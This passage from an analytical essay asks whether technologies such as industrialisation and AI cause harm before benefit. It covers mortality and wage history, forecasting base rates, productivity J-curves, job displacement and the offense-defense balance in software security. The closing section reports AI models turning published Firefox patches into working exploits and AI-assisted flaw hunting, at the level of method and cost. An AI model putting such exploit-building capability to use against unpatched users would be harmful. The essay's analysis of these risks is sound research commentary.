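Historians disagree about whether industry caused this. Szreter and Mooney described a mortality crisis in the manufacturing cities between about 1830 and 1850. Davenport (2021), in *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*, replies that there is no robust evidence of a major fall in life expectancy there. She accepts that deaths among young children rose until the 1860s, but they rose in the countryside as well as in the towns, and factories are unlikely to have caused the deaths in farming villages.

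Migration makes the national figures even harder to interpret. Suppose 35 people in every thousand die each year in towns and 20 in the countryside. If a tenth of the population moves from the countryside to the towns, the national death rate rises by 1.5 per thousand, although neither place has become less healthy. The people who moved face more danger, perhaps in return for better pay, but someone who saw only the national figures might conclude that life had become more dangerous for everyone.

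Life expectancy in Britain improved for about 60 years, stagnated for 50 and then improved again. This roughly fits the three phases in the forum post, except that the middle phase was flat instead of clearly worse than before industrialisation.

### The people whom machines replaced

Hand-loom weavers, a smaller group, suffered far more than the averages show. They earned 75 old pence a week in 1770 and 276 in 1805, but only 75 again by 1830. Mechanical spinning first helped them by increasing the demand for weaving, and then the power loom ruined them. Crafts puts their number at 240,000 in 1820 and 43,000 in 1850. In the 1840s, Engels wrote that a weaver thought himself lucky to make six or seven shillings (72 to 84 pence) a week by working 14 to 18 hours a day. For these workers, things got better before they got worse, and many died before the general rise in wages.

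Engels accepted that cheaper goods can increase demand and lead to new factories. But he pointed out that this takes years, that people have to learn factory work young to do it well, and that the next invention may take the new job too. He had a political case to make, and some of his figures came from a leader of the Chartists, a working-class movement for political reform. Still, his account helps explain why weavers stayed in a dying trade. People who had lost other work to machines turned to hand-weaving, which crowded the trade and pushed its pay down further.

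Meanwhile, new kinds of work were appearing. Crafts reports that the number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6% to 15.4% of all families. Clerks could gain a lot while weavers lost a lot, since the new jobs could go to other people.

The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found a similar split when machines took over the work of American telephone operators, most of them young women, between the world wars. Ten years later, former operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of the workforce. Young women who reached working age afterwards were about as likely to have jobs as those before them, because other work had grown, though some of it paid less. A forecaster would therefore find lasting harm if she followed the displaced operators, but hardly any bad period if she followed employment among young women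 in general.

### Technologies that helped from the start

The forum post's author lists some exceptions, and thinks that vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control did good immediately and kept doing so, and that refrigeration, washing machines and bicycles arguably did too. The evidence for smallpox vaccination is strong. Davenport credits it with a significant role in the fall in urban deaths after about 1800. The case for sanitation is less clear. One reader argued that better sanitation created poverty in countries where farming had not yet improved, because the population outgrew the food supply. The author was doubtful and wanted more evidence, which the reader did not provide.

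One proposed explanation for the difference is that directly good things help at once, while technologies of production and coordination mainly strengthen people who are already powerful, at everyone else's expense. But calling a technology "directly good" nearly restates the result that it helped at once. To be testable, the rule has to sort technologies before their effects are known, for example by whether they act on people's bodies and homes or on how work is organised.

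Electricity would then count against the rule. It reorganised work, but another reader argued that it was valuable to people as soon as they were connected and did little harm to those still waiting. Factories took decades to become more productive with it, but that delay was not itself a harm. The author replied that electrification was a debatable case, and a far smaller revolution without information technology. The result therefore depends heavily on whether electricity and computing are grouped as one case. If they are, surveillance and the mental-health effects of smartphones count as harms of electrification.

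Other borderline cases depend on the author's judgement. ChatGPT put the printing press among the beneficial technologies, but the author rejected this because religious war and propaganda came before mass literacy. Bicycles changed how people travelled, but the author discounts them because they came after trains and so changed little on a large scale. Both decisions are defensible, but the author made them after seeing the outcomes, when it is easy to find a reason to exclude an awkward case.

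The claim about power also depends on the dispute over British wages. By Allen's figures, factory owners gained at the expense of workers, but by Crafts's, they gained at the expense of landlords, the more established elite. And people with power may gain most from a technology while everyone else gains a little, which would increase inequality without making anyone worse off.

Institutions may matter as much as the kind of technology. One reader compared AI to oil, which has ruined some countries but not Norway, where the government was strong before the oil arrived. The author answered that oil is also a smaller part of Norway's economy, but agreed that regulation stopped the worst abuses of the industrial revolution. The factory returns support the point about regulation. Between 1835 and 1839 the number of children under 13 in textile factories fell from 55,455 to 33,566, and their share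 of the workforce fell from 15.6% to 7.9%, although total employment rose. The census report attributed this partly to Parliament. You's evidence of hidden child labour in 1851 is a reason for caution about so steep a fall.

AI does not fit neatly on either side of the rule, since one system can help design a vaccine and also replace office workers. The author also doesn't count harm that comes from a technology failing. A few vaccines have done harm, including one against the respiratory virus RSV that made the illness worse, but the author classes these as failures of the technology, not effects of it working. Treating AI the same way would leave out many of the accidents that people fear most.

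### Count the cases under two classes

Calculating a base rate requires choosing a class of cases, defining the outcome and counting. The forum post supports at least two classes. The first is the five largest transformations, and the author judges that harm came first in all five. The second is every technology the author clearly sorts into harmful-first or beneficial-first, which adds six beneficial-first ones. Harm came first in 5 of these 11.

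With so few cases, the raw share of harmful ones is a poor estimate, since five out of five would imply that harm is certain. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds two imaginary cases, one harmful and one not, so k harmful cases out of n give an estimate of (k + 1) / (n + 2).

We could also judge the cases more strictly, including one only if there are measurements of ordinary people's lives, and concluding that harm came first only if the average person became worse off than before. By that test, harm came first with farming but not with British industry, judging by wages and life expectancy. There are no comparable measurements for writing or iron, and none that settle the question for electricity and computing taken together. In the larger class, vaccines, sanitation and infection control would count as beneficial, and the three household inventions would drop out.

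| Class | Harm came first | Raw share | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest, author's verdicts | 5 of 5 | 100% | 86% |
| All eleven, author's verdicts | 5 of 11 | 45% | 46% |
| Five largest, measured cases only | 1 of 2 | 50% | 50% |
| All eleven, measured cases only | 1 of 5 | 20% | 29% |

The estimate falls from 86% to 29% even though the historical facts are the same. A single case can also change it. If we count industrialisation as harmful because of the deaths of young children in the mid-nineteenth century, the last two estimates rise to 75% and 43%. If we count electricity separately from computing, as a beneficial case, the first estimate falls from 86% to 75%.

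All five cases were judged to fit the pattern, but only three can test it, because the idea came from the other two, farming and industry. If harm came first only half the time, three cases drawn at random would all fit one time in eight, compared with one in 32 for five cases. The verdicts on those three also came from a chatbot answering a leading question.

There is also no agreement about which class AI belongs to. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) makes three comparisons. Like nuclear technology, AI could do irreversible harm on a global scale. Like the industrial revolution, it reorganises work, and here Makrehchi considers short-run shocks inevitable and long-run growth likely. It also continues the sequence from personal computers to the internet and mobile phones, which widened access to useful tools but weakened privacy. Makrehchi thinks all three comparisons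 hold at once. This is a reasonable description, but it doesn't give forecasters a rule for weighting the three classes.

Makrehchi finds some reassurance in how past societies eventually adapted to even the most disruptive events by building new institutions. One of his examples is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the continents after 1492. European states adapted to it, but much of the indigenous population of the Americas died. The historical record also can't include a technology that ended human life, because nobody would have survived to record it. Ćirković found the same bias in the record of natural disasters.

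The forum post suggests a more alarming comparison, the emergence of a new and smarter species. Other kinds of human, such as the Neanderthals, disappeared after ours spread. Their case would support "worse throughout", with no recovery for the group that lost its position. But this too is a single case, and it involved competition between animals for land and food, so it shows what could happen but is little help in estimating how likely it is.

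A forecaster can combine several classes by weighting them. Someone who thinks AI equally likely to belong with the five largest transformations and with the wider group of eleven would average 86% and 46% to get 66%, about the same as the post's odds of 2 to 1. Giving the five largest a weight of only one fifth yields 54%. The weights have to come from an argument about what AI is like, and evidence can change them. Makrehchi suggests several tests, including whether labour markets, schools and law adapt to AI within years or are overwhelmed within months. If they are overwhelmed, that would be a reason to give computing less weight.

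### From ten thousand years to one

The author also uses history to guess how long a bad period might last. The bad period that followed the start of farming lasted 10,000 years, and the one that followed industrialization lasted about 100, or a hundredth as long. If AI's is shorter by the same proportion, it might last perhaps a single terrible year.

Two points cannot establish a trend, and the answer changes with small changes to the inputs. British life expectancy stagnated for about 50 years, and using 50 instead of 100 in the formula gives three months. If farming's bad period lasted 5,000 years and industry's lasted 100, the formula gives two years. The sequence also omits writing, iron and computing, although the author counts them among the five largest transformations and puts two of them between farming and industry.

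The formula also assumes that the speed of the technology decides how long the harm lasts, but some harms depend on slower processes. A worker who loses her trade at 45 has about 20 years left until retirement, however quickly software improves, and a government may need several elections to agree on a new system of support. Other harms could begin and end quickly because the technology moves fast. The author imagines a very capable AI arranging a basic income before it eliminates any jobs, so that the bad period lasts for weeks or never happens, but calls such outcomes science fiction.

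A shorter bad period isn't necessarily milder. As the author says, even a brief transition could include biological weapons or nuclear war, and either could kill more people in a week than the power loom harmed in fifty years. Britain's weavers lost their livelihoods over decades, which at least gave their children time to enter other trades.

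## Check the argument that economic costs come first

Two economic mechanisms could put AI's costs ahead of its benefits. One is the productivity J-curve, in which firms spend years reorganising around a new technology before they see the benefits. In the meantime, they get less measured output from the same labour and machinery, though everyone may keep their job. The other is displacement, in which AI takes over jobs faster than people can find new ones. Output then holds up or rises because machines do the work, but the workers they replace lose their pay. Weak productivity figures are therefore not an early sign of mass unemployment, and a forecaster who cites both mechanisms should say which one she expects, and when.

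### How productivity can fall on paper

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain this by what firms have to do besides buying computers. A general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. To profit from one, a firm has to redesign its processes, train its staff and give its managers time to learn. This effort builds a lasting asset, but accountants mostly treat it as a running cost and leave the asset off the balance sheet. Statisticians therefore count the effort but not the asset, even years later when it helps to produce extra output that they do count.

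Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. For two years it moves ten of them from production to building a new AI-based system of working. The system is worth the 20 units they would otherwise have made. From year 3, all 100 workers return to production and together make 106 units a year. If the firm had to rent the system, the rent would be 4 units a year.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 (each) | Year 3 onwards |
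|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers building the system | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Goods sold | 100 | 90 | 106 |
| Measured productivity | 100 ÷ 100 = 1.00 | 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90 | 106 ÷ 100 = 1.06 |
| True productivity | 100 ÷ 100 = 1.00 | (90 + 10) ÷ 100 = 1.00 | 106 ÷ (100 + 4) = 1.02 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 18%, ending 6% above where it began. True productivity never falls and ends only 2% higher. Once the firm spends a steady amount to maintain the system and the hidden asset stops growing, the two measures grow at the same rate again.

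Nobody in this firm has to be worse off during the dip. All 100 workers keep their jobs and wages. The owners give up 20 units of sales, as they might for any investment, and at 6 extra units a year they recover them in a little over three years. If every firm in a country did this at once, people would have fewer goods to share unless they imported more or cut other investment, so they would notice a 10% dip. But they would be saving for later rather than being harmed.

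The upswing needs the same caution. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) treats productivity and national output as partial signals of how well people live. In the example, the owners could keep all 6 extra units.

A dip doesn't guarantee a later rise. If the new system fails, the firm makes 100 units in year 3 instead of 106 and never recovers the 20 it lost. Its accounts for years 1 and 2 would look the same as the successful firm's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that productivity growth may have been weak in the 2010s simply because the promise of the new technology was unfounded.

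Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock market values to estimate the hidden assets. Suppose a firm buys computers for $1 million and investors then value the firm at $3 million more than before. They would attribute the other $2 million to the training and reorganisation that went with the computers. In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) calculate that counting the assets that accompany computer hardware and software raises the level of American productivity to 15.9% above the official figure by the end of 2017. For AI itself, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a small but growing effect.

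This method relies on share prices being accurate. If investors overvalue AI companies, it will count assets that don't exist, and an ordinary bubble will look like the bottom of a J-curve.

### Electric motors as the precedent

The standard precedent is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried their power to the machines. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and changed little else. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up cheaper, lighter buildings.

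This took decades. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990) reports that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery, and that they took roughly two more decades to reach half. They supplied about 78% by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one (Devine 1983). Productivity gains were also slow to arrive. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright 1999) describes a three-decade "productivity pause" in American manufacturing, followed by growth of more than 5% a year from 1919. David and Wright attribute the acceleration to a new type of factory designed around electric power.

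The episode is good evidence that benefits can arrive late, but much weaker evidence that costs come first. Factories that had hardly any motors in 1899 can't have spent much on reorganising around them in the 1890s, so something else must explain the first ten years of the pause. And a pause means slow growth, which leaves people no poorer than before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite Engels' pause as an example, but it fits the model less well because, in Allen's figures, output per worker grew and only wages lagged.

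### What AI did to American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the dip inside individual businesses. They worked with the US Census Bureau, which asked factories in 2021 how much they used AI for tasks such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. The sample covers about 28,500 factories. In separate data, they compared about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017, and tracked their growth until 2021. The AI was mostly machine vision, prediction software and smarter robots, since the data end before businesses had access to chatbots like ChatGPT.

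They scored each business on an index of AI use and measured differences in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how widely businesses vary. Three methods gave three estimates of the early loss:

| Comparison | Productivity with one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|
| Different plants in 2021, allowing for size, industry, machinery and management | 1.3% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower |
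| Plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise | About 44% lower |

The 44% figure is the most striking and the least secure. To separate the effect of AI from other differences between plants, McElheran and colleagues used managers' answers about what was holding AI back. Plants where the manager did not cite a lack of AI expertise used slightly more AI, by 0.08 of a standard deviation, and produced about 6% less per worker. If expertise affects output only through AI use, this small difference in AI use caused the whole 6% gap. The estimate is so large because it is for a full standard deviation of AI use, which means scaling the effect up by twelve. If something unrelated to AI contributed to the 6% gap, its effect is scaled up by twelve too.

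McElheran and colleagues did check whether expertise affected output for reasons unrelated to AI. In small workshops that make one-off products, and in firms with a single plant, expertise made no detectable difference to AI use. If it affected output in some other way, the effect should still have appeared in those plants, and it did not. This is reassuring, but they apply the 44% loss to marginal adopters and don't present it as typical. Those adopters were about 3% of their sample and often lacked the digital records that AI needs.

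The smaller estimates have a weakness too. AI-using plants produced about as much per worker as similar plants without AI, and fell behind only when McElheran and colleagues also accounted for how much machinery each plant had.

Losses on this scale are too small to produce a bad period for a whole country. If every manufacturer took the 2% loss in the same year, manufacturing output would fall by 2%. If 3% of plants, of average size, each lost 44%, manufacturing output would fall by 1.3%. Firms adopt at different times, so the actual drop would be smaller.

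McElheran and colleagues, however, attribute the businesses' loss to "costly adjustment (not just mismeasurement)", so their J-curve differs from the one in the example. As plants used more AI, half-finished goods piled up between the stages of production, managers bought robots, and the workforce shrank. In plants at least 25 years old, managers also dropped routines that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary employees and making sure everyone knew the production targets. The researchers estimate that dropping these routines explains roughly half of the loss at the older plants. They could not follow the workers who left, so the study doesn't show whether those people found other jobs.

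Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with 0.8% more employment growth, in a sector that shrank by 1.5%, and about 0.5% more revenue growth.

The estimates imply that firms younger than about 13 years had no early loss, and that the later advantage in revenue disappeared for firms older than about 40. Firms that were expanding into new markets also lost less than others.

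The recovery is less certain than the loss. McElheran and colleagues could measure later growth only in firms that survived until 2021, so their estimates of the recovery leave out any firm that AI helped to ruin. They warn that the long-term results may be worse than they estimated, and they could not tell when, or whether, the gains outweighed the losses. In the abstract of an earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, they claimed "causal evidence" for the whole J-curve, but that phrase does not appear in the December 2025 abstract. MIT Sloan's summary for managers, *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, calls the decline temporary without these qualifications.

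### How fast people lose jobs and find new ones

Displacement is a better candidate for serious harm. If 12% of the workforce lose their jobs each year and take four months (a third of a year) to find another, then 12% × 1/3 = 4% of the workforce is unemployed at any moment. Unemployment, and with it the harm, grows if more people lose their jobs each year or if they take longer to find new ones.

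Now suppose AI replaces 30% of all jobs and just as many new ones appear, so that everybody who loses a job eventually finds another. If d is the share of the workforce that AI displaces each year, T the average search in years and L the length of the wave in years, the extra unemployment at its peak is

d × T × (1 − e^(−L/T))

The last factor is close to 1 for a long wave. It lowers the peak in a short wave, which ends before the number of job-seekers has fully built up.

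| Years in which AI replaces 30% of jobs | Displaced each year | Peak if the search takes 1 year | Peak if the search takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| 5 | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| 2 | 15% | 13% | 19% |

These figures are in addition to ordinary unemployment. US unemployment was under 5% in 2025 and has stayed above 10% for long only during the Great Depression, according to Transformer's January 2026 article *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. If 30% of jobs were lost over five years and each worker took a year to find a new one, total unemployment would rise to about 10%. If the same losses were spread over 30 years, they would barely show up in the statistics.

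The rise in unemployment is also temporary. If a wave of job losses lasts two years and workers take a year on average to find new jobs, extra unemployment falls from 13% at the end of the wave to under 5% within a year and under 2% within two. AI would only have to be unusually fast to produce this worse-then-better sequence.

But in this model, a faster wave does not increase the total time that people spend out of work. Each displaced worker searches for a year on average, whether the wave lasts two years or thirty, so a fast wave concentrates the same hardship in a shorter period.

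That changes if the number of openings is limited. Suppose employers can take on only 5% of the workforce a year beyond their normal hiring. If AI displaces 5% a year for six years, everyone can move straight into a new job. If it displaces 15% a year for two years, employers will have hired 10% by the end, but 20% will still be out of work, and hiring them will take another four years. The faster displacement creates unemployment that the slower one would have avoided. Real labour markets probably lie between the two models, since a large supply of job-seekers encourages some firms to expand, while mass layoffs cut spending and discourage others.

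Neither model covers people who never find work again. If one in five displaced workers gives up looking, 6% of the workforce will still be out of work after the displacement ends. The speed of displacement affects that share only if long unemployment makes more people give up. Those who do return may earn less, as many former telephone operators did.

### Why Amodei expects AI to be different

Amodei first describes how labour markets usually recover, using farming as his example. Machines first helped farm workers with parts of the job, which made them more productive and raised their pay. When machines did 90% of the job, people could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Eventually machines did nearly everything, and people moved to factories. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and the figure is now in the low single digits.

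That enormous change was gradual. A fall of 88 percentage points over 250 years averages about 0.35 points a year. By the arithmetic above, that would add about 0.35 percentage points to the unemployment rate if each job search took a year. Amodei accepts that AI could follow the same path, but says he would "bet pretty strongly against it" for four reasons.

His first argument is about the speed of change. In two years, he writes, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, including engineers at Anthropic. He concedes that speed alone would make the transition unusually painful but would not stop employment from recovering. This matches the table, where faster change raises the peak but does not prevent the recovery. His example shows that software engineering changed quickly, but it does not show that employers will replace people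 at the same rate, because an engineer who hands her coding to AI may still have her job.

Amodei's second reason is AI's cognitive breadth. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities, so AI could disrupt all three fields at once. Graduates then couldn't move from one to another, as they could if AI disrupted only one, and T in the formula would go up. Amodei adds that AI will also be good at the new jobs that automation would normally create. Transformer quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who similarly says that displaced workers would have "nothing to switch to".

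An argument that AI will take the new jobs as well as the old ones supports "worse throughout" for anyone who lives on wages, because the harm would not pass. It also conflicts with the table's assumption that new jobs replace the lost ones.

His third reason is that AI seems to be advancing in general ability, from mediocre coder to strong coder to very strong coder. People can retrain if a machine replaces a particular skill, but they can do much less if it outperforms everyone below a certain level of general ability. Amodei fears that those people could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". Ruan reviews some contrary evidence from studies of professional writing and customer support, in which AI tools helped the weakest or least experienced workers most. But people in those studies worked with AI on limited tasks. By Amodei's own account of farming, machines help workers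 for a while before they replace them, so AI could help weaker workers at first and still replace them later.

The last reason is that AI developers quickly fill the gaps that machines usually leave for people. If a machine makes widgets but people still do the 1% of the work that is loading raw material, the same workforce can load enough for 100 times as many widgets. The workers keep their jobs because the machine can't do that 1%. With AI, companies measure where each model is weak, collect examples of those tasks and train the next model on them. Amodei says developers fix nearly every such weakness quickly, often within months. For example, early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, which many people took for a permanent flaw.

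In Amodei's example, the workers who load the machines keep their jobs only if customers want 100 times as many widgets. If a machine does 90% of the work and customers buy only four times as much, employers need 60% fewer workers, even though people must still do the other 10%. Such gaps therefore protect jobs less reliably than his example suggests, which if anything strengthens his conclusion. But training better models won't close every gap, because a law may require a human signature or a patient may want a human nurse.

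Amodei is only slightly less sure of his view when he considers that last possibility. He notes that many people already find AI easier to talk to about their problems than a therapist. He also doubts that workers can rely on physical jobs for long, since AI can speed up the development of robots. Economists argue from comparative advantage that people can still gain from trade with a partner who is better at everything, because each side does what it is relatively best at. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, even tiny transaction costs could make trade with humans pointless, and that wages might be very low in any case.

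The four reasons support two different predictions. Speed implies a peak followed by recovery, while breadth, the ability ladder and the closing of gaps all suggest that many people will never get their old earning power back. Amodei expects AI eventually to do everything, so the "better" half of his account depends on redistribution rather than re-employment. He suggests that national output might grow by 10 to 20% a year, and proposes that governments tax the gains, perhaps with a tax aimed at AI companies. Firms could also keep paying employees who no longer contribute anything in the usual economic sense. His bad period would end when the money reached people if we measure household income, but it might never end if we measure employment.

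He also sees the political difficulty and worries about the same loss of leverage that creates Sterri's paradox. He hopes billionaires will accept a good tax to avoid a bad one, but that does not resolve the problem.

### Does slow adoption prevent the harm?

The main reply to Amodei is that a technology can improve quickly and still spread slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view, which they call "AI as normal technology". Transformer gives the usual reasons for it. Organisations need years to fit a new tool into their work, people have to learn to trust it with sensitive tasks, and nobody can collect real-world data faster at will. Large parts of the economy also depend on physical work in unpredictable places, where robots still do badly.

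Forecasts that assume slow adoption predict only a small rise in unemployment. Late in 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would be ready to take over, or heavily assist with, about 5% of jobs in the next decade. Even if AI took over all of these jobs, it would displace an average of 0.5% of the workforce a year. If each displaced worker took a year to find a new job, unemployment would rise by half a percentage point. Transformer reports that Goldman Sachs expects a similar increase while workers adjust.

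The factory data support this side. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on how many plants use AI, reports that only 22.8% used any in 2021, although nearly all kept digital records. Managers most often blamed the cost or the lack of a suitable use. Plants that had been more productive were no more likely to have adopted AI, and McElheran and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is that organisations aren't ready for it. However, AI in these factories often had to fit in with a production line, a constraint that doesn't apply to an accountant using a chatbot.

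Amodei agrees that slow adoption is real, and says it is why his forecast about entry-level office jobs allows up to five years, even though AI might be able to do them sooner. But he writes that "diffusion effects merely buy us time". He also doubts that adoption will be as slow as people predict. He says businesses are taking up AI faster than any earlier technology, although his company sells it to them. Where established firms are slow, he expects start-ups to help them adopt it or to take their customers.

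He concedes more than he intends with the word "merely," because the severity of a temporary harm depends on how quickly the change happens. Electric motors took about 30 years to go from under 5% of factory power to 78%. If AI replaced 30% of jobs over 30 years instead of five, the peak in unemployment would fall from 6% to 1%, and most people would never notice a bad period. Many older workers would retire before AI reached their jobs, and young people could choose other careers. The only version of the worry that slow adoption doesn't answer is the permanent one, in which there is eventually no work to move to, however long people have to prepare.

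An occupation can lose jobs quickly even when average adoption is slow. Only a small part of British industry ran on steam when the power loom ruined the hand-loom weavers. The start-ups Amodei describes could have a similar effect. If a new firm with ten employees took the business of an old one with a thousand, all thousand could lose their jobs at once, even if the old firm never adopted AI. So besides low usage across the economy, defenders of the slow-adoption argument need to show that the most exposed occupations shrink slowly enough for retirement and ordinary job changes to absorb the loss.

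Those who expect a bad period have to show that AI will displace more workers each year than the labour market can absorb, and impressive new models are not evidence of that. If they also predict a recovery, they need to say what will cause it. New jobs can bring a recovery only if there is some kind of work that AI won't soon do more cheaply. Redistribution requires a government willing and able to tax the gains.

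The most useful statistic for telling these futures apart is how long displaced workers take to find a job at similar pay. If layoffs rise but searches take no longer than before, the labour market is absorbing the displaced workers and the peak should pass. If searches keep getting longer even after layoffs have levelled off, workers are probably running out of comparable jobs to move into.

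## Check the argument that dangerous uses outrun defences

The misuse argument depends on how slowly defenders adjust, just as the economic argument depends on how slowly workers and firms do. A criminal who gets a more capable AI system can use it the same day, against whichever target is weakest. The people who protect a hospital or a power grid have to cover every weak point, and they need money, staff and permission before they can change anything. This explains why harm might come first, but not why things would then get better, since a defender who is always slower could stay behind.

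Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give a reason to expect the advantage to change sides. They ask what happens if attackers and defenders both increase their effort in the same proportion. A wall along half of a country's border is nearly useless because an invader can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. In 1940 the German army took advantage of such a gap. France had not extended its fortifications, the Maginot Line, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

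While defences are thin, extra effort on both sides mostly helps the attacker, who can concentrate on the gaps. The attacker loses this advantage once the defender can cover everything. AI matters here because it makes extra effort cheap. An organisation that can run one copy of a program that looks for weaknesses can often afford to run a thousand.

### A program with 100 flaws

Large programs contain flaws that can let an intruder in. Attackers want flaws that defenders haven't found, because defenders fix the ones they know about.

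Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share p of them, independently of each other. Attackers find 100p flaws. Defenders have missed a share 1 − p of those, so the number that attackers can still use is

100 × p × (1 − p)

If each side finds 10% of 100 flaws, attackers find ten and defenders have, on average, repaired one of those, which leaves nine. If each side finds half, attackers find 50 and defenders have repaired 25 of them, which leaves 25. At 90%, attackers find 90 and defenders have repaired 81 of them, which leaves nine. If both sides find every flaw, defenders repair them all and none are left.

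The recovery comes late even in this simple version. If each side starts by finding 10% of the flaws, the expected number of usable flaws falls back to its starting level only when each side finds 90%. One flaw may be enough to break in, and attackers can expect fewer than one usable flaw only when both sides find about 99 of the 100.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume for simplicity that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic. If attackers and defenders run similar AI systems, they may tend to find the same flaws, and if they found exactly the same 50, attackers would have nothing left to use. Assuming no new flaws is too optimistic, because programmers (and now AI systems) keep writing code. If each year brought 100 new flaws, attackers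 would gain nine usable ones every year even if each side found 90% of them.

For these reasons, Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous. They are more confident about the long run, if defenders' tools find a large majority of the flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

### When repairs lag behind discoveries

The formula also assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. Suppose they leave 30% of those flaws unrepaired, perhaps because nobody maintains the program any more or its users never install the update. Defenders then close only 0.7p of all the flaws, which leaves attackers with 100 × p × (1 − 0.7p) flaws.

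Publishing a repair can make this worse. Anyone can compare the old code with the new code and work out what was wrong, so attackers may learn about flaws they would never have found. If they learn about all of them, they have the 100p(1 − p) flaws that only they found, plus the 30p that defenders found but have not repaired.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders repair all they find | 30% of finds stay unrepaired | 30% stay unrepaired and attackers learn of every find |
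|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| 50% | 25 | 33 | 40 |
| 70% | 21 | 36 | 42 |
| 90% | 9 | 33 | 36 |
| 100% | 0 | 30 | 30 |

If 30% of the flaws found go unrepaired, the danger hardly falls. Attackers still hold 30 flaws when both sides can find everything, more than three times as many as at the start. If half or more went unrepaired, the number would never fall, however good the tools became. Whether software security ends up better therefore depends at least as much on repairing flaws as on finding them.

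Attackers can learn from published repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this for the research organisation Epoch AI with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it privately. They gave it access to repairs that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced a working attack for about $1,000 of computing, and did so for six recent versions of the browser.

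The result doesn't hold for all software. iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiment, says that the same approach failed against Google's Chrome even after about $100,000 of spending. The Firefox attacks also needed one flaw that no published repair had revealed, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. But turning repairs into attacks used to require scarce experts, and Anthropic found in its own tests that its models can now do much of this work. It warned that the risk will grow as models improve.

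### Are the flaws running out?

Firefox is also the best place to look for signs of the reversal, because Mozilla has repeatedly used new AI systems to search it for flaws. In February 2026 Anthropic used its Claude Opus 4.6 model to find 22 flaws in Firefox, more than anyone reported in any month of 2025. In April, when Mozilla had access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

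Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders now have a chance to win "decisively", although a company may have to put everything else aside to do it. Mozilla used to think it was unrealistic to eliminate all zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about before the developers do. It aimed instead to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them.

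Then OpenAI searched the same browser with GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, and found 81 more flaws that Mozilla rated as highly severe. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that several generations of leading AI models had already helped to harden Firefox. It is good that defenders found these flaws first, but the earlier searches had not come close to finding everything. The total in the example is fixed at 100, whereas each new AI system may find kinds of flaw that earlier ones couldn't. Defenders could therefore find nearly all the flaws that this year's systems can find and still miss most of those that next year's will.

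We can estimate how far along the process is from how much the two sides' discoveries overlap. In the example, the share of one side's discoveries that the other side has also made is p. So if two teams searched the same version of a program separately and 90% of their finds matched, either few flaws would be left or the teams' tools would be so alike that attackers could find little that defenders had missed. Both would favour the defence. If only 10% matched, the most dangerous years would probably still be ahead.

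The number of disclosed flaws is a poorer guide, because a disclosure usually means that somebody reported a flaw instead of exploiting it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a jump in disclosures after Claude Mythos. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes another wave in October, which some people called "Black October", and expects the rise to take a long time to level off. He says the strain on emergency response teams looks like the system working. He is also wary of treating cryptocurrency thefts as evidence of new harm, since they were happening long before these models existed.

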